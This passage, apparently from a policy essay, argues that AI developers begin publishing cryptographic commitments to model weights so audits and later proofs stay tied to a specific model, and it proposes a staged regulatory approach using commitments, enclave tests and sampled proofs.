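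The strongest reason to start publishing commitments now is that nobody can backdate them. A developer that publishes a commitment to a model's weights today and keeps the weights can answer questions about that model years later, perhaps with a much faster proof system. Schnabl and colleagues describe a car operator who has to prove in court, after an accident, that an audited model was driving. Brundage and colleagues point out that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and commitments would help with this too. If a verdict includes the model's commitment, customers can see that the verdict no longer applies when the developer changes the weights.

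Tlaie and Farrell argue that delay could entrench opaque practices, and suggest starting with high-stakes uses and the most capable models. A regulator could require proofs for small classifiers today. For large language models, it could require a commitment and an enclave test now, and ask for proofs on a random sample of answers wherever a suitable proof system exists.
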